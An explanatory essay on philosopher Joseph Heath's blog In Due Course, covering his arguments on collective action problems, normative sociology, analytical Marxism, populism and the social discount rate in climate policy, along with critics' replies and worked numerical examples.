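# In Due Course, Joseph Heath's blog on philosophy and public policy

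## The blog, its author and his main tools of argument

In Due Course is the blog of Joseph Heath, a professor of philosophy at the University of Toronto who writes about politics, economics and public policy. It began in 2014 as a group blog with a Canadian focus, became inactive at the end of the decade, and returned in 2023 as Heath's own newsletter on Substack.

Heath comes from Saskatoon, Saskatchewan. He studied under Charles Taylor at McGill University and then took his doctorate under Thomas McCarthy at Northwestern University, where Jürgen Habermas also taught him. His training was in critical theory, the tradition of the Frankfurt School, a group of German thinkers who wanted to explain society in order to criticize and change it. Heath still places his work in this tradition, but he takes many of his tools of argument from economics and game theory (the mathematical study of choices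 whose results depend on what other people choose). As a result, his posts often start from a problem the left cares about and reject the left's explanation of it.

Five of his books bear on the posts. In *The Efficient Society* (2001) he attributes Canada's success to its commitment to efficiency and traces many social ills to failures of cooperation. In *The Rebel Sell* (2004) he and the journalist Andrew Potter argue that countercultural rebellion never threatened consumer capitalism. They preferred the critique of the economist Thorstein Veblen, who saw the luxuries of a rich society as badges of status; First Things' *Consumerism again* quotes their verdict that it is "far more penetrating" than any twentieth-century theory. In *Enlightenment 2.0* (2014) he examines how much individual reasoning depends on the institutions and surroundings that support it. In a review, the statistician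 Cosma Shalizi accepted the general theme but had "a lot of doubts" about Heath's version. The other two books are academic works. In *The Machinery of Government* (2020) he considers which principles should guide civil servants, given that they make much policy themselves, and in *Philosophical Foundations of Climate Change Policy* (2021) he defends the assumptions behind climate policy analysis against the environmental ethicists who reject them.

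### The blog and its successor

Heath (2014) announced the site on March 5 of that year in *A new Canadian public affairs blog*, published on the web page of the university's Centre for Ethics, which he then directed. He named Catherine Dauvergne, Daniel Weinstock, Colin Macleod and Jocelyn Maclure as fellow contributors. Potter, Idil Boran, Vasiliki Bednar and Patrick Turmel also wrote for the blog. Some posts are in French. The title comes from an old joke about the Fabians, British socialists who believed in reform by small steps. In the joke, they chant for gradual change, and when asked when they want it, they answer "in due course". The blog's *About Us* page describes the contributors as "not out to set the world on fire".

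Readers came mostly for Canadian politics. The most popular post of the first year, according to In Due Course's *In due cake*, was Heath's on Rob Ford, the scandal-prone mayor of Toronto. Traffic roughly doubled in the second year, to about 280,000 page views. *In due cake 2* reports that an open letter about the Conservative Party's election tactics was by far the most popular post, with 49,024 page views.

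In *What I've been up to*, Heath dates the old blog from 2014 to 2018, though the archive has one later post, from May 2019, marking fifteen years of *The Rebel Sell*. He stopped because he had a backlog of half-finished academic books and found public debate "ridiculously toxic". He later let the domain lapse, and the University of Toronto now hosts a backup of the posts. He chose Substack partly because almost all of the old blog's traffic came through the big platforms, and he felt that by writing for free he was letting Google, Twitter and Facebook make money from his work. The newsletter is nevertheless free, because he already draws a public salary.

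Reletter, a commercial directory of newsletters, lists *In Due Course* as weekly, with 43 issues. Forty-three weekly issues would fill less than a year, so either the count is old or the blog appears less often than weekly.

The blog's subjects have widened since Heath spent most of the pandemic in the United States, and he now writes much more about that country, particularly about race and immigration. An annotated reading list by Dan Frank, a Canadian admirer, includes posts on carbon taxes, public pensions, daycare, cancel culture, Iain M. Banks's science fiction and the theory that absent-minded professors are asserting dominance. One of the Substack essays, on John Rawls and Western Marxism, reached many people outside the newsletter's usual audience; Schliesser (2024), in *On Heath and the demise of western Marxism*, described it as "widely shared". The posts are connected by a common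 method, and its main feature, according to Frank, is that Heath finds collective action problems that other people overlook.

### Collective action problems

In a collective action problem, each person does what is best for them and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people who all prefer peace will still fight if no state makes them keep it. Heath's post on the subject, *Hobbes's difficult idea*, borrows its title from an essay by the economist Paul Krugman on why people struggle with comparative advantage, a principle of trade theory. Heath admits that he heard the standard illustration of a collective action problem several times before he saw that it was more than a puzzle.

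An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Two countries, A and B, can each cut their emissions or carry on as before. A cut costs the country that makes it 3 units and improves the climate for both, which is worth 2 units to each. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B cuts | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A carries on** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

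If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting too and 2 by carrying on. If B carries on, A gets −1 by cutting and 0 by carrying on. Whatever B does, A gains a unit by carrying on (game theorists say that A "defects"), and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 0, when they could have had 1 each by cutting.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other and who both go to jail for longer as a result. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) defines the game only by how each player ranks the outcomes. The best is defecting while the other cooperates, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. The climate example has the same order, with values of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

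The problem gets worse with more countries. Suppose there are *n* countries, and a cut costs the country making it *c* and brings every country a benefit of *b*. A country that cuts alone loses *c* − *b*, but if all of them cut, each gains *nb* − *c*. There is a collective action problem whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*. If the cost stays at 3 and the benefit at 2 but the number of countries rises to 100, full cooperation would bring each country 197 units, but each would still do better by 1 unit if it left the cutting to others.

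Both countries in this game understand the table and know that 0 is worse than 1, but knowing this doesn't change either one's best move. Heath makes this point against Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whose book *The Collapse of Western Civilization* is about a society that foresees climate disaster and fails to act. He says they never consider a collective action problem, so they have to look for a defect in people's beliefs. Either scientists have failed to explain how bad things will be, or everyone is captive to an ideology, "market fundamentalism". Heath thinks each diagnosis leads to a spiral. Scientists issue a warning, nothing happens, and they issue a louder one. Critics expose the ideology, people agree but carry on as before, and the critics conclude that a deeper ideology must be at work.

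Some of the best objections are in the comments under the post. A reader who signs as Virginie doubted that climate change fits the model. She imagined a rich American oil shareholder and a Senegalese subsistence farmer, and made up levels of well-being for each of them ten years on. Cooperation leaves the shareholder at 950 instead of 1,050 and the farmer at −30 instead of −50. Because the shareholder loses by cooperating, this is not a prisoner's dilemma, and Virginie would call it an injustice. Heath replied that unequal gains are not a problem for his view, but granted that an outright loser is. Following the economist Ronald Coase, he argued that without obstacles to bargaining the parties would have agreed on a different outcome, for instance with the victims paying the polluter to stop.

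That reply works only if the harm is larger than the cost of preventing it, and in Virginie's figures it isn't. The farmer gains 20 from a change that costs the shareholder 100, so no price would suit both. Another commenter compared whole countries over a longer period and supposed that unchecked warming would cost the United States, Canada and Senegal each more than cutting emissions would. On those numbers, all three gain from a joint cut and Heath's description fits. Whether it fits therefore depends largely on who the players are and how large the damage is, which are empirical questions. Virginie's complaint about justice applies in either case, since a bargain in which Senegalese farmers pay oil shareholders would look outrageous even if it were efficient. In his climate book, Heath firmly maintains that climate change is fundamentally a collective action problem, not one of distributive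 justice.

A third commenter defended Oreskes and Conway on different grounds. The usual solution to a collective action problem is for a government to change the incentives, here with a price on carbon, and Canadian politicians avoided one because opponents would call it "job killing". If voters believe that, ideology helps to explain why governments don't act, even though it doesn't explain why individuals keep driving. This seems right, but Heath's account still partly applies between countries, because most of the benefit of any single country's carbon tax goes to other countries.

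### Positional goods

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term, and another economist, Robert Frank, did much to spread the idea. Legal Planet's *the environment as a non positional good* (2010) gives an example from the research Frank draws on. People say they would rather have a $300,000 house in a city where the median house costs $200,000 than a $400,000 house where the median is $600,000. Envy may play a part, but a simpler reason is that parents want the better schools, which are in the relatively expensive neighborhoods, and not every house can be relatively expensive.

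Competition over such goods is also a collective action problem. If every family buys a house one size larger, their ranking stays the same and they all have bigger mortgages. Heath usually calls this "competitive consumption". In the post *These houses are the source of a great many problems*, he uses it to explain why Canadian families felt as pressed as ever, and met any talk of a carbon tax with outrage, even though income per person had more than doubled in his lifetime. Prompted by a development of enormous houses in Brampton, outside Toronto, he argues that this competition absorbs the extra money. It also absorbs technical progress, because better insulation lets people heat a larger house for the same bill. He concludes that most of what a tax cut returns to households goes to waste.

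One reader answered that the race can't be inevitable, because Europeans are about as rich and have the same technology but live in smaller homes. Another suggested that people get used to whatever they have and want something better than their last house, whatever the neighbors own. Heath had raised this process, adaptation, earlier in the comments, where he wrote that it runs parallel to competition and that writers do not always distinguish the two. The distinction matters for policy, because a tax on large houses could slow a race between neighbors but would do little for people who want to improve on their last house.

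### Normative sociology

The third tool is a diagnosis of how other people go wrong. The philosopher Robert Nozick jokingly defined "normative sociology" as "the study of what the causes of problems ought to be". Heath turned the joke into a working concept in his post *On the problem of normative sociology*. In June 2015, the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution recommended it in *Normative Sociology*, which sent him many readers, and Heath's post became one of the old blog's best known.

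Heath argues that people confuse the moral order with the causal order. They feel that A ought to be the cause of a problem B, and believing that it is becomes a sign of decency, so anyone who asks for evidence seems to be excusing A. Conservatives do this too, for example when they blame divorce on tolerance of homosexuality. Heath worries more about the left because it is more eager to fix problems, and a remedy aimed at the wrong cause will be useless or harmful.

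He finds four sources of the error. One is the wish for a policy lever, which he illustrates with the "social health gradient", the strong correlation between people's health and their socio-economic status. The correlation persists even where access to health care is fairly equal. Socio-economic status combines wealth and social standing. Governments can redistribute wealth, but they can do almost nothing about standing, and people who receive transfers may even lose some of it. Heath says he has sat through countless talks that open with socio-economic status, drift into discussing wealth alone, and end by recommending redistribution. The speakers focus on wealth because governments can change it, but none of them has shown that wealth is the part of socio-economic status that harms health.

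Another source is the fear of "blaming the victim". If Heath throws a beer bottle out of his window and hits a passerby, the passerby's decision to take a walk is also a cause of the injury, but no one would blame them for it. Likewise, one can find that poor countries' own institutions keep them poor without blaming the people who live there. When a correlation could run either way, people also pick the direction they like. Conservatives say that bad choices make people poor and liberals say that poverty leads to bad choices, while Heath suspects that each contributes to the other. The last source is the feeling that a great evil must have great effects. Heath sees this feeling in books that trace a long list of social ills to inequality.

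The post offers little evidence, and when readers complained, Heath answered, "dude, it's a blog post". This limits the argument, because someone can have a motive for believing that A causes B and still be right. In the health example, Heath identifies a bad inference but gives no figures on how much of the gradient comes from wealth and how much from social standing, so redistribution might still work. He had also written that quantitative methods make normative sociology pretty much impossible, but after a reader pointed out that misreading correlations is a quantitative mistake, he said only that they make it "harder".

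His target has shifted since then. In 2015 he added a note to say that he meant philosophers and political theorists, and that the label had nothing to do with how real sociologists work. In a more recent Substack essay, *Why do sociologists think that they are critical theorists?*, he criticizes sociology directly, partly for the old confusion of cause with blame. Many sociologists, he writes, look for the "root causes" of crime in a person's background and conclude that the offender is not responsible. He argues that every decision has causes outside the person's control, so if such causes excuse anyone, they excuse everyone. Heath concludes that responsibility has to rest on a moral theory about when it is right to hold people to account, not on where a chain of causes begins.

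### Effective altruism and longtermism

Mistakes about causes matter most when people are spending money to fix a problem. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. Its supporters compare charities by what they achieve per dollar, and many pledge a share of their income to the most effective ones, such as those that hand out bed nets against malaria.

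Longtermism, which developed largely within that movement, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders argue that future people may vastly outnumber those now alive, and that a life does not matter less because it comes later. They therefore give great weight to preventing human extinction. In his climate book, by contrast, Heath defends discounting costs and benefits according to how far off they are.

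## The essays on Marxism and populism, and their critics

Two of Heath's Substack essays drew detailed replies. In one, from August 2024, he explains why the leading academic Marxists of his youth became liberals. In the other, from October 2025, he explains why populism has grown and why the right has gained so much more from it than the left.

### From exploitation to equality

When Heath was an undergraduate, the most exciting people in political philosophy were the analytical or "no-bullshit" Marxists, who were restating Marx's theory with the tools of modern philosophy and economics. They included the Oxford philosopher Gerald Cohen and the economist John Roemer. In *John Rawls and the death of Western Marxism*, Heath describes how their views ended up close to those of John Rawls, the American philosopher who defended equality as a principle for society's basic institutions.

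Marx always said he was predicting the fall of capitalism, not condemning it. Heath thinks this was never believable, and by the 1970s it was no longer useful, because wages had risen and workers had no obvious selfish reason to want a revolution. Marxists therefore needed to say what was morally wrong with capitalism. The natural answer was that it exploits workers, because they are entitled to the fruits of their labor and their employers keep part of them.

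The libertarian Robert Nozick used that premise against them. In his best-known example, a million people each pay an extra 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. If workers own whatever their labor brings in, Chamberlain owns the full $250,000, and a government that taxes him to help the poor is taking what he earned by his labor. So a Marxist who starts from exploitation has trouble objecting to some very large inequalities.

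Roemer made the problem worse with a model economy in which the poor exploit the rich and stay poor. Suppose, in a simplified version, that a day's work with a sack of seed yields one sack of grain on top of the seed used, that each sack can be sown once a season, and that a day's work without seed yields a third of a sack. Anna owns three sacks of seed and Ben owns one. Anna wants more grain, while Ben would rather rest. Anna works three days with her own seed, then borrows Ben's for a fourth day and pays him half a sack for it. She keeps the other half, which is more than she could produce that day without seed. Ben lives on grain that Anna's labor produced, so in Marx's technical sense he exploits her. But she finishes the season with three and a half sacks to eat, while he has half a sack. Banning the rent would end the exploitation but leave Ben, who is already poorer, worse off.

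Anyone who dislikes both exploitation and poverty therefore has to decide which matters more. In Heath's telling, Cohen agonized over Nozick for most of a decade, then visited Princeton and found that left-wing philosophers there weren't worried at all, because they had never believed that people own everything they produce. They were egalitarians who objected directly to poverty amid plenty, and Rawls had given them a theory to support that objection. Cohen realized that he too cared more about inequality, and the others made similar moves. On Heath's account, Rawls made Marxism superfluous without anyone refuting it, and what survives in public debate is "a religion without a theology".

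The political philosopher Chris Bertram thought Heath's history of analytical Marxism was sloppy. Some of the mistakes he lists in *On Joseph Heath's account of the trajectory of analytical Marxism* (Bertram 2024) are minor. Heath credited Cohen with two books on Nozick when he wrote only one, and originally said that Cohen visited Harvard instead of Princeton (since corrected). Other mistakes affect the story itself. Cohen was "puzzled and heartened" by his colleagues' calm in the 1970s, but the Princeton visit did not convert him, and he kept working on Nozick for another twenty years. He never gave up the view that exploitation is unjust, and his last big book attacked Rawls for not being egalitarian enough. Marx also denied that workers are entitled to everything they produce, since society has to provide for people who cannot work.

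Readers added to the list under Bertram's post. One, signing as Harry, pointed out that the historian Robert Brenner is still a Marxist, that the sociologist Erik Olin Wright remained one all his life, and that Allen Buchanan, whom Heath counts among the converts, never was one. Another reader, Michael, defended Heath by arguing that he had said only that Rawls cleared the way for Marxists to become egalitarians, not that they all adopted Rawls's theory. This is a fair reading of the essay, but it doesn't justify the claim that "every single one" of the core theorists became a liberal.

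Schliesser, who is no Marxist, accepted the thesis with some allowance for exaggeration and asked why Marxists would want a moral theory at all. He answered that they had already given up much of what made Marxism distinctive, above all dialectical materialism, which was supposed to connect theory with revolutionary practice. They were also working in philosophy departments at a time when economists studied how society works and political philosophers studied how it ought to work, so a Marxist who rejected moral theory had no obvious place there. If that's right, the drift toward Rawls partly reflects how universities divide up subjects. Bertram disputed some of this in the comments. The economist John Quiggin, who values Marx mainly for his work on economic crises, suggested there that Keynes, rather than Rawls, had displaced Marx on that subject.

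The logical part of Heath's argument holds up well against these criticisms because it doesn't depend on anyone's biography. Exploitation and inequality do not always go together, as the case of Anna and Ben shows, so a theory built only on exploitation will sometimes favor the rich. Bertram's point about Marx gives Marxists a way to avoid the Chamberlain objection, but they then need another account of why exploitation is wrong. Timothy Sommers, commenting on Schliesser's post, argued that every plausible account is about whether people share the product fairly, which is close to the position Heath says the Marxists ended up with.

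The historical part of Heath's argument is weaker, and he relies on it. He gives some weight to the fact that several of the century's best philosophers worked on exploitation for two decades and all gave up. That fact deserves less weight if Cohen still thought exploitation unjust and Wright remained a Marxist. The choice is also less stark than Heath suggests, since one can, as Cohen finally did, rank inequality as the worse problem and still object to exploitation.

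### Reason and its surroundings

According to Heath, inequality is the left's remaining complaint. In his essays on populism, he argues that most voters don't care about it, and he uses the psychology in *Enlightenment 2.0* to explain why.

That book relies on a distinction the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive. Reasoning can't change its conclusions, which is why a visual illusion persists after we learn that it is one. System 2 is slow and effortful, works through explicit steps and can correct its own mistakes. According to Shalizi's summary of the book in *Enlightenment is Other People*, Heath thinks people can be rational in two ways. They can use System 2 to override their intuitions, but this is too tiring to keep up for long. Far more often, they rely on customs, institutions and physical surroundings that lead System 1 to the answer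 System 2 would have reached. Heath concedes to conservatives that many inherited traditions work this way. But he worries that advertisers, television and political operatives are making the surroundings worse by finding ever better ways to trigger intuitions before anyone has time to think.

The economist Alex Tabarrok objected in a review of Heath's book that markets also reward reasoning, especially at work, and that IQ scores have gone up. Heath replied in the post *Response to Tabarrok* that companies plan more rationally because of how they organize decisions, not because their staff are more rational, and that a high IQ doesn't make someone rational. But he agreed that his remedies were feeble and called the book "a work of profound pessimism". He expected legislatures to matter much less as courts and civil servants did more of the governing, and eleven years later he was writing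 about a revolt against rule by experts.

### Populism as a way of thinking

Political scientists often use Cas Mudde's definition of populism as an ideology that sets "the pure people" against "the corrupt elite" and wants politics to express the people's general will. Heath (2025), in *Populism Fast and Slow*, finds this too thin. The definition has to cover both Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil, so it includes little about what populists believe, and it doesn't explain why the European right has benefited so much more from populism than the left. The main alternative, which treats populism as merely a strategy for winning elections, doesn't easily explain why populists in different countries share so many ideas, including a dislike of foreigners and central banks, or why they keep attacking the courts after they have won.

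Heath's solution is that populism is a strategy, but one that favors System 1. When some members of the elite take up a foolish theory, others are usually willing to oppose it. But when common sense is wrong, nearly everyone who studies the evidence rejects it, and the public has few allies among the elite. Resentment builds up on those questions, and populist politicians take them up. On immigration, for example, it seems obvious that newcomers take jobs, but it takes more thought to see that they also spend money and so create demand for labor.

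Punishment is another, and Heath explains it by regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad or good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Imagine a performer who averages 70 points. Each time, luck independently adds 10, subtracts 10 or does nothing, with equal probability. After a 60, the next score will be 60, 70 or 80, so it is better two times in three and never worse. After an 80, the reverse is true. A teacher who scolds every 60 and praises every 80 will therefore see scores tend to rise after scolding and fall after praise, though neither has any effect. To discover this, the teacher would have to leave some 60s unscolded and compare the scores that follow. Most people never make that comparison, so experience leads them to overrate punishment. Likewise, a government that gets tough after an unusually bad year for crime would probably have seen crime fall anyway.

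Heath uses the same idea to explain several other habits of populists. In a collective action problem, the harm you suffer is other people's fault, so the intuitive response is to punish them, usually by refusing to cooperate yourself, which makes the problem worse. Conspiracy theories come naturally, and rejecting them takes deliberate checking. The rule of law requires politicians to accept the same limits they would want for their opponents, which is hard for politicians who think that they are good and that rules exist to stop bad people. Donald Trump seems honest even when he says false things, because he so obviously says whatever he is thinking.

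Heath also has an explanation for the anger about politically correct language. He compares using it to taking a Stroop test, in which a person sees the word "red" in blue ink and has to name the color of the ink, suppressing the urge to read the word. Someone who has to say "unhoused" must similarly suppress "homeless" when it comes to mind. Educated people do this fluently, and to everyone else they seem to be showing off.

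Social media made the strategy much more effective. Faster communication favors the faster kind of thinking, and populists no longer need to get past editors and party officials to reach the public. Heath had already blamed social media for cancel culture in *A Simple Theory of Cancel Culture*, reposted as *Cancel Culture* (2024). He argues there that the phenomenon arose because social media changed how people interact, not from political or cultural causes, and that the same practices have appeared all over the world among people of very different politics. Daily Nous' *Philosophical Norms & Cancel Culture* (2024) reports his related worry that philosophers are at particular risk because they are used to discussing a claim calmly without endorsing it, a convention the public does not recognize.

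### The left's dilemma

If voters are rebelling against people who are good at abstract thinking, attacks on billionaires are aimed at the wrong people. In *The prospects for left-wing populism* (2025), Heath says that a populist talks only about things people can picture. Everyone can picture the price of orange juice on a shelf, but the "cost of living" and inequality are abstractions. People compare themselves with siblings, neighbors and old classmates, so Jeff Bezos's yacht is too remote to make them envious.

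This creates a dilemma for populist politicians, who have to accept the public's picture of a problem even though, in a complex society, that picture is usually wrong. Heath discusses two cases in an article for The Atlantic, reposted as *Populism and the Cognitive Elite* (2025). Zohran Mamdani won the New York mayoral election after promising cheaper food from city-run grocery stores, even though grocers have thin margins and most of the cost arises further up the supply chain. Heath thinks Mamdani probably knew this, and that his hardest task would be to break such promises and do something useful instead. Chávez, by contrast, meant what he said. Because sellers appear to cause rising prices, he ordered them to stop raising them. Some foods could then be sold only at a loss, so producers withdrew them from the market.

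The dilemma is real for price controls, but less so for some other demands. *Who are the People, in Populist Fantasy?* (2025) agrees with Heath and quotes a left-wing acquaintance who dismissed Obamacare because a doctor "should just be free". A commenter, G. Verloren, replied that other rich countries already come close to that, with patients getting simple treatment and leaving the complications to professionals. In this case, a slogan anyone can picture does correspond to a workable policy, as long as experts run it. The left can also appeal to its own gut feelings. Leslie (2025), in *Why TikTok Can't Take All the Blame For Populism*, suggests two: that taxing the rich could pay for everything, and that nuclear power is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

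### Are the elites right, and is the psychology?

Heath admits that intellectuals fall for fads, but his theory needs them to be right on the issues that populists exploit. *The Populist Revolt Against Our Cognitively Impaired Cognitive Elites*, a reply on Substack, denies that they are. On crime, it cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who credits mass incarceration and better policing with much of the fall in American crime in the 1990s. Regression to the mean does not refute Pinker's claim, because it shows only that people would overrate punishment even if punishment had no effect. Prison also keeps prisoners from robbing people on the street, whether or not it teaches them a lesson. On migration, the reply says that Angela Merkel admitted millions of asylum seekers to Germany out of altruism, not after careful analysis. If so, some voters were objecting to that decision, not to analytical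 thinking.

Diogo Costa, who heads the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, accepts Heath's account of the strategy but doubts that the "cognitive elite" is a single group. In *Economic populism all the way down* (2026), he separates specialists, such as a criminologist who knows the data on reoffending, from academics, such as Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, who made a theory out of setting the people against an elite. Laclau and Mouffe are awkward for Heath because they defended populism in difficult books that took a great deal of analytical, or System 2, thinking.

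Some evidence supports Heath. In the Financial Times' *Why populism became popular*, the economist Tim Harford cites a study of the 2016 American election which found that Facebook users shared false stories favoring Trump nearly four times as often as false stories favoring Hillary Clinton. That fits the idea that populism appeals to people who judge quickly, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that more people were writing false stories for Trump's side.

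Shalizi reviewed *Enlightenment 2.0* before Heath wrote the populism essay, but his objections also apply to it. He doubts that Heath needs two systems. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber regard reasoning as an intuitive ability that evolved for arguing with others, and Shalizi thinks most of Heath's social criticism would still hold if they were right. A weaker version of the populism essay's argument could also hold, since it requires only that some correct conclusions take more effort to reach than the wrong ones.

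The research Heath relied on is a bigger problem. The book draws on social priming, Brian Wansink's studies of eating, and "ego depletion", the theory that self-control runs down with use. Much of this work has since been discredited. Ego depletion matters most because Heath now describes populism as a rebellion against a society that demands constant self-control. People may resent those demands even if their willpower never runs out, but that claim would need its own evidence.

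Shalizi also doubts that people used to be more rational. America in 1955 had McCarthyism, violent white supremacy and a panic over comic books. He suspects, though he isn't sure, that voters are about as sensible as they ever were, and that modern communications let people with the same delusion find each other, whereas their errors would once have canceled out. Heath believes the trouble is speed, in which case slowing social media down should help. But if Shalizi is right, slowing it down would do little as long as people could still find each other.

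## Effective altruism and what we owe the future

Heath's dispute with effective altruists is mostly about future people. He argues, mainly in his work on climate policy, against the common longtermist premise that their lives matter just as much as present ones. None of the 27 posts that Frank recommends is about effective altruism itself.

Heath is closer to the movement on giving. One of his arguments against spending very heavily on climate policy is that the same money might do more good if spent on clean drinking water or malaria research. Effective altruists often make this kind of comparison. Someone could accept everything Heath says about the future and still give a tenth of their income for bed nets.

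### The social discount rate

To compare future costs and benefits with present ones, governments use a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which an analysis reduces the weight of whatever comes later. Economists usually build it from two parts:

r = δ + ηg

Here *r* is the social discount rate. The first part, δ (delta), is pure time preference, which gives well-being less weight only because it comes later. In the second part, *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

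Suppose a $1 million harm will happen in 100 years, η is 1, and *g* is 2%. If δ is 0, then *r* is 2%. Dividing $1 million by 1.02¹⁰⁰, which is about 7.2, gives $138,000. If δ is 1.5%, then *r* is 3.5%, the divisor is about 31, and the same harm counts as only $32,000.

Future people will be about 7.2 times as rich as we are, so losing $1 million will reduce their well-being as much as losing $138,000 would reduce ours. Discounting the loss to $138,000 therefore doesn't treat them as less important. But if the harm is a year of severe pain, and money doesn't make the pain easier to bear, growth is no reason to discount it. The pain counts in full if δ is 0, but less than a quarter as much as the same pain today if δ is 1.5%. Only δ reduces the weight of well-being itself, and it is the part of the discount rate that most philosophers reject.

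Dietz, Groom and Pizer, in *Weighing the costs and benefits of climate change to our children*, find that a typical analysis gives a dollar of harm a century from now about one-twentieth the weight of a dollar of harm today, which falls between the two results above. Small changes in the discount rate have large effects on policy. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the official American estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was $42 under Barack Obama, $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden. It attributes much of the change to the discount rate.

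### Why carbon taxes are low

In 2016 Canada was preparing a national carbon price, and environmentalists wanted to know how a tax of about US$30 a tonne could deal with a global threat. The tax would add roughly 10 cents to the price of a litre of gasoline, which had just fallen by more than that. Heath addressed the question in his post *Why are carbon taxes so low?* The tax matches the best estimate of the damage a tonne of emissions does, and he gives five reasons for doing less than the maximum.

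Heath explains in the comments that two of the five determine the discount rate, and that growth is the more important. Climate damage builds up gradually over decades, while incomes compound every year. During the Kyoto negotiations, China asked why it should cut emissions while it was poor, when doing so would be much easier in 20 years. Heath thinks this was a good argument, since the Chinese economy did grow fourfold. Slower growth in a poor country also leads to more deaths, because infant mortality falls and people live longer as incomes rise. A policy that stops China from building coal plants should therefore prevent roughly as many deaths from climate change as it causes by keeping people poorer.

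Heath admits that China can make the same argument again today. China could also make it in 20 years, so the argument for waiting needs a second step that identifies when the damage exceeds the gains from delay.

The other consideration behind the rate is what Heath calls "reasonable partiality for the present", which corresponds to δ. In his most direct attack on the longtermist premise, he argues that if future people have equal standing with people alive now, they will always outweigh them because there are more of them, and "no actual person ever gets any actual benefit".

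The remaining three reasons are about what a carbon price is for. Heath doesn't believe that every country will agree to leave cheap fuel in the ground. He expects the problem to end when clean energy becomes the better buy, and the purpose of the price is to steer research that way. He also thinks that Canada, a cold country that emits about 20 tonnes per person when about 2 would be sustainable, should pay others to cut emissions once it has made the cheap cuts at home. Finally, Canada could help in other ways. It could spend billions so that Bangladesh benefits in 80 years, when the average Bangladeshi will be six times richer. Heath asks readers to imagine Ottawa announcing a program for First Nations communities whose first benefits would arrive in the twenty-second century.

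The sixfold figure compares future Bangladeshis with present ones, but Canadians would be paying. Suppose the average Canadian now has ten times the income of the average Bangladeshi (an invented round number). In 80 years the average Bangladeshi would still be poorer than the Canadian who paid, and with η at 1, a dollar would be worth about 1.7 times as much to the Bangladeshi. On those numbers, the growth argument for discounting fails. Heath's comparison with other aid still holds, because a dollar given to a Bangladeshi today would be worth ten times as much as it is to the Canadian.

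One reader asked why Heath described this as help at all, when a carbon price covers damage that Canadians will do to others. It's a good question, because Heath himself writes, in explaining Canada's share, that the moral requirement is to pay the full cost of our emissions. If Canadians owe Bangladeshis for flooding their land, paying for someone else's clean water doesn't settle the debt. Heath does insist that the price of carbon should not be zero, whatever else governments do for the future.

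Another reader, Sam, who had worked in energy, wanted climate policy to work like insurance because the climate can shift suddenly and the worst outcomes could be ruinous. Heath replied that insurance spreads losses among many people who face similar risks, but there is only one planet. He wrote that cutting emissions makes a catastrophe less likely, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can already measure the value of that.

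He is probably right about the method, but the answer depends heavily on whether the analysis includes the bad cases. The earlier example, with a harm of $1 million and δ at 0, changes if there is a 5% chance that growth fails and people in 100 years are half as rich as we are. In that case the harm would hurt them as much as losing $2 million would hurt us. The average is then 0.95 × $138,000 + 0.05 × $2 million, or about $231,000. That is two-thirds higher than before, even if the harm is no larger when growth fails.

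None of this requires Heath to be a utilitarian. In his climate book he justifies carbon pricing as a term of fair cooperation, under which people pay for the costs they impose on others. But people in 2200 can't do anything for us in return. Heath answers that reciprocity can be indirect, with each generation receiving from the last and giving to the next. But if each generation benefits only later ones, cooperation for mutual advantage is hard to distinguish from simply doing good for them, which is close to the utilitarian view he wanted to avoid.

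### The case for pure time preference

Heath (2013), in *Justifying a Positive Social Discount Rate*, a talk at the University of Toronto, complained that philosophers had made themselves irrelevant to climate policy. Nearly all of them wanted δ to be zero, which was so far from anything economists were considering that policymakers stopped listening. He thought they had moved too quickly from the claim that an event is equally good or bad whenever it happens to the claim that we are forbidden to discount it. A stranger's broken leg is as bad as your child's, for instance, but you may still drive your child to the hospital first.

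Heath developed two arguments in *Climate Ethics* (2017). One uses reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Suppose that well-being counts equally at every date. Investments compound, so over a long enough period a dollar saved will do more good than a dollar spent now. Each generation should therefore live as frugally as it can and invest the rest. But every later generation will face the same choice, so none may ever enjoy the proceeds. Heath concludes that, since this is absurd, or at least extremely radical, we should give up the initial assumption.

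Economists' standard model of saving makes the argument exact. Imagine a society that earns a constant return *R* on its wealth and wants the greatest total well-being over an unlimited future. Where a best plan exists, the society consumes a fixed share of its wealth each year:

share consumed = (δ + (η − 1)R) / η

When η is 1, the share equals δ, so a society with a δ of 1.5% consumes 1.5% of its wealth each year. As δ falls toward zero, so does consumption. When δ is zero, there is no best plan, because it is always better to delay consumption further.

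The same formula also shows that a high η can offset a δ of zero. If the return is 3%, δ is 0 and η is 2, the society again consumes 1.5% of its wealth each year. It saves no more than before, because the people it would be saving for will be richer and need the money less. So the argument works against a δ of zero only if η is low. But a high η would also justify enormous transfers to the poor today, since at an η of 2 a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a tenth of your income. Many effective altruists would welcome that conclusion, but no government acts on it.

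Heath's other argument is about how institutions divide responsibility. People can believe that suffering matters equally everywhere and still want each government to look after its own citizens first, since it knows more about their needs and can help them more cheaply. In the same way, each generation could take responsibility mainly for itself and the next one or two. *Positive Social Time Preference*, the corresponding chapter of the climate book, has three lines of argument, one more than the paper.

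The comparison with governments works better for helping than for harming. Canada can leave famine relief in another country mostly to that country's government, but it must not cause the famine, and carbon emissions do cause harm. The practical reasons for dividing up responsibility are the cost of helping distant people and uncertainty about whether the help will work. Economists already account for both elsewhere in the analysis, so using them to justify a positive δ counts them twice.

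### The case for zero

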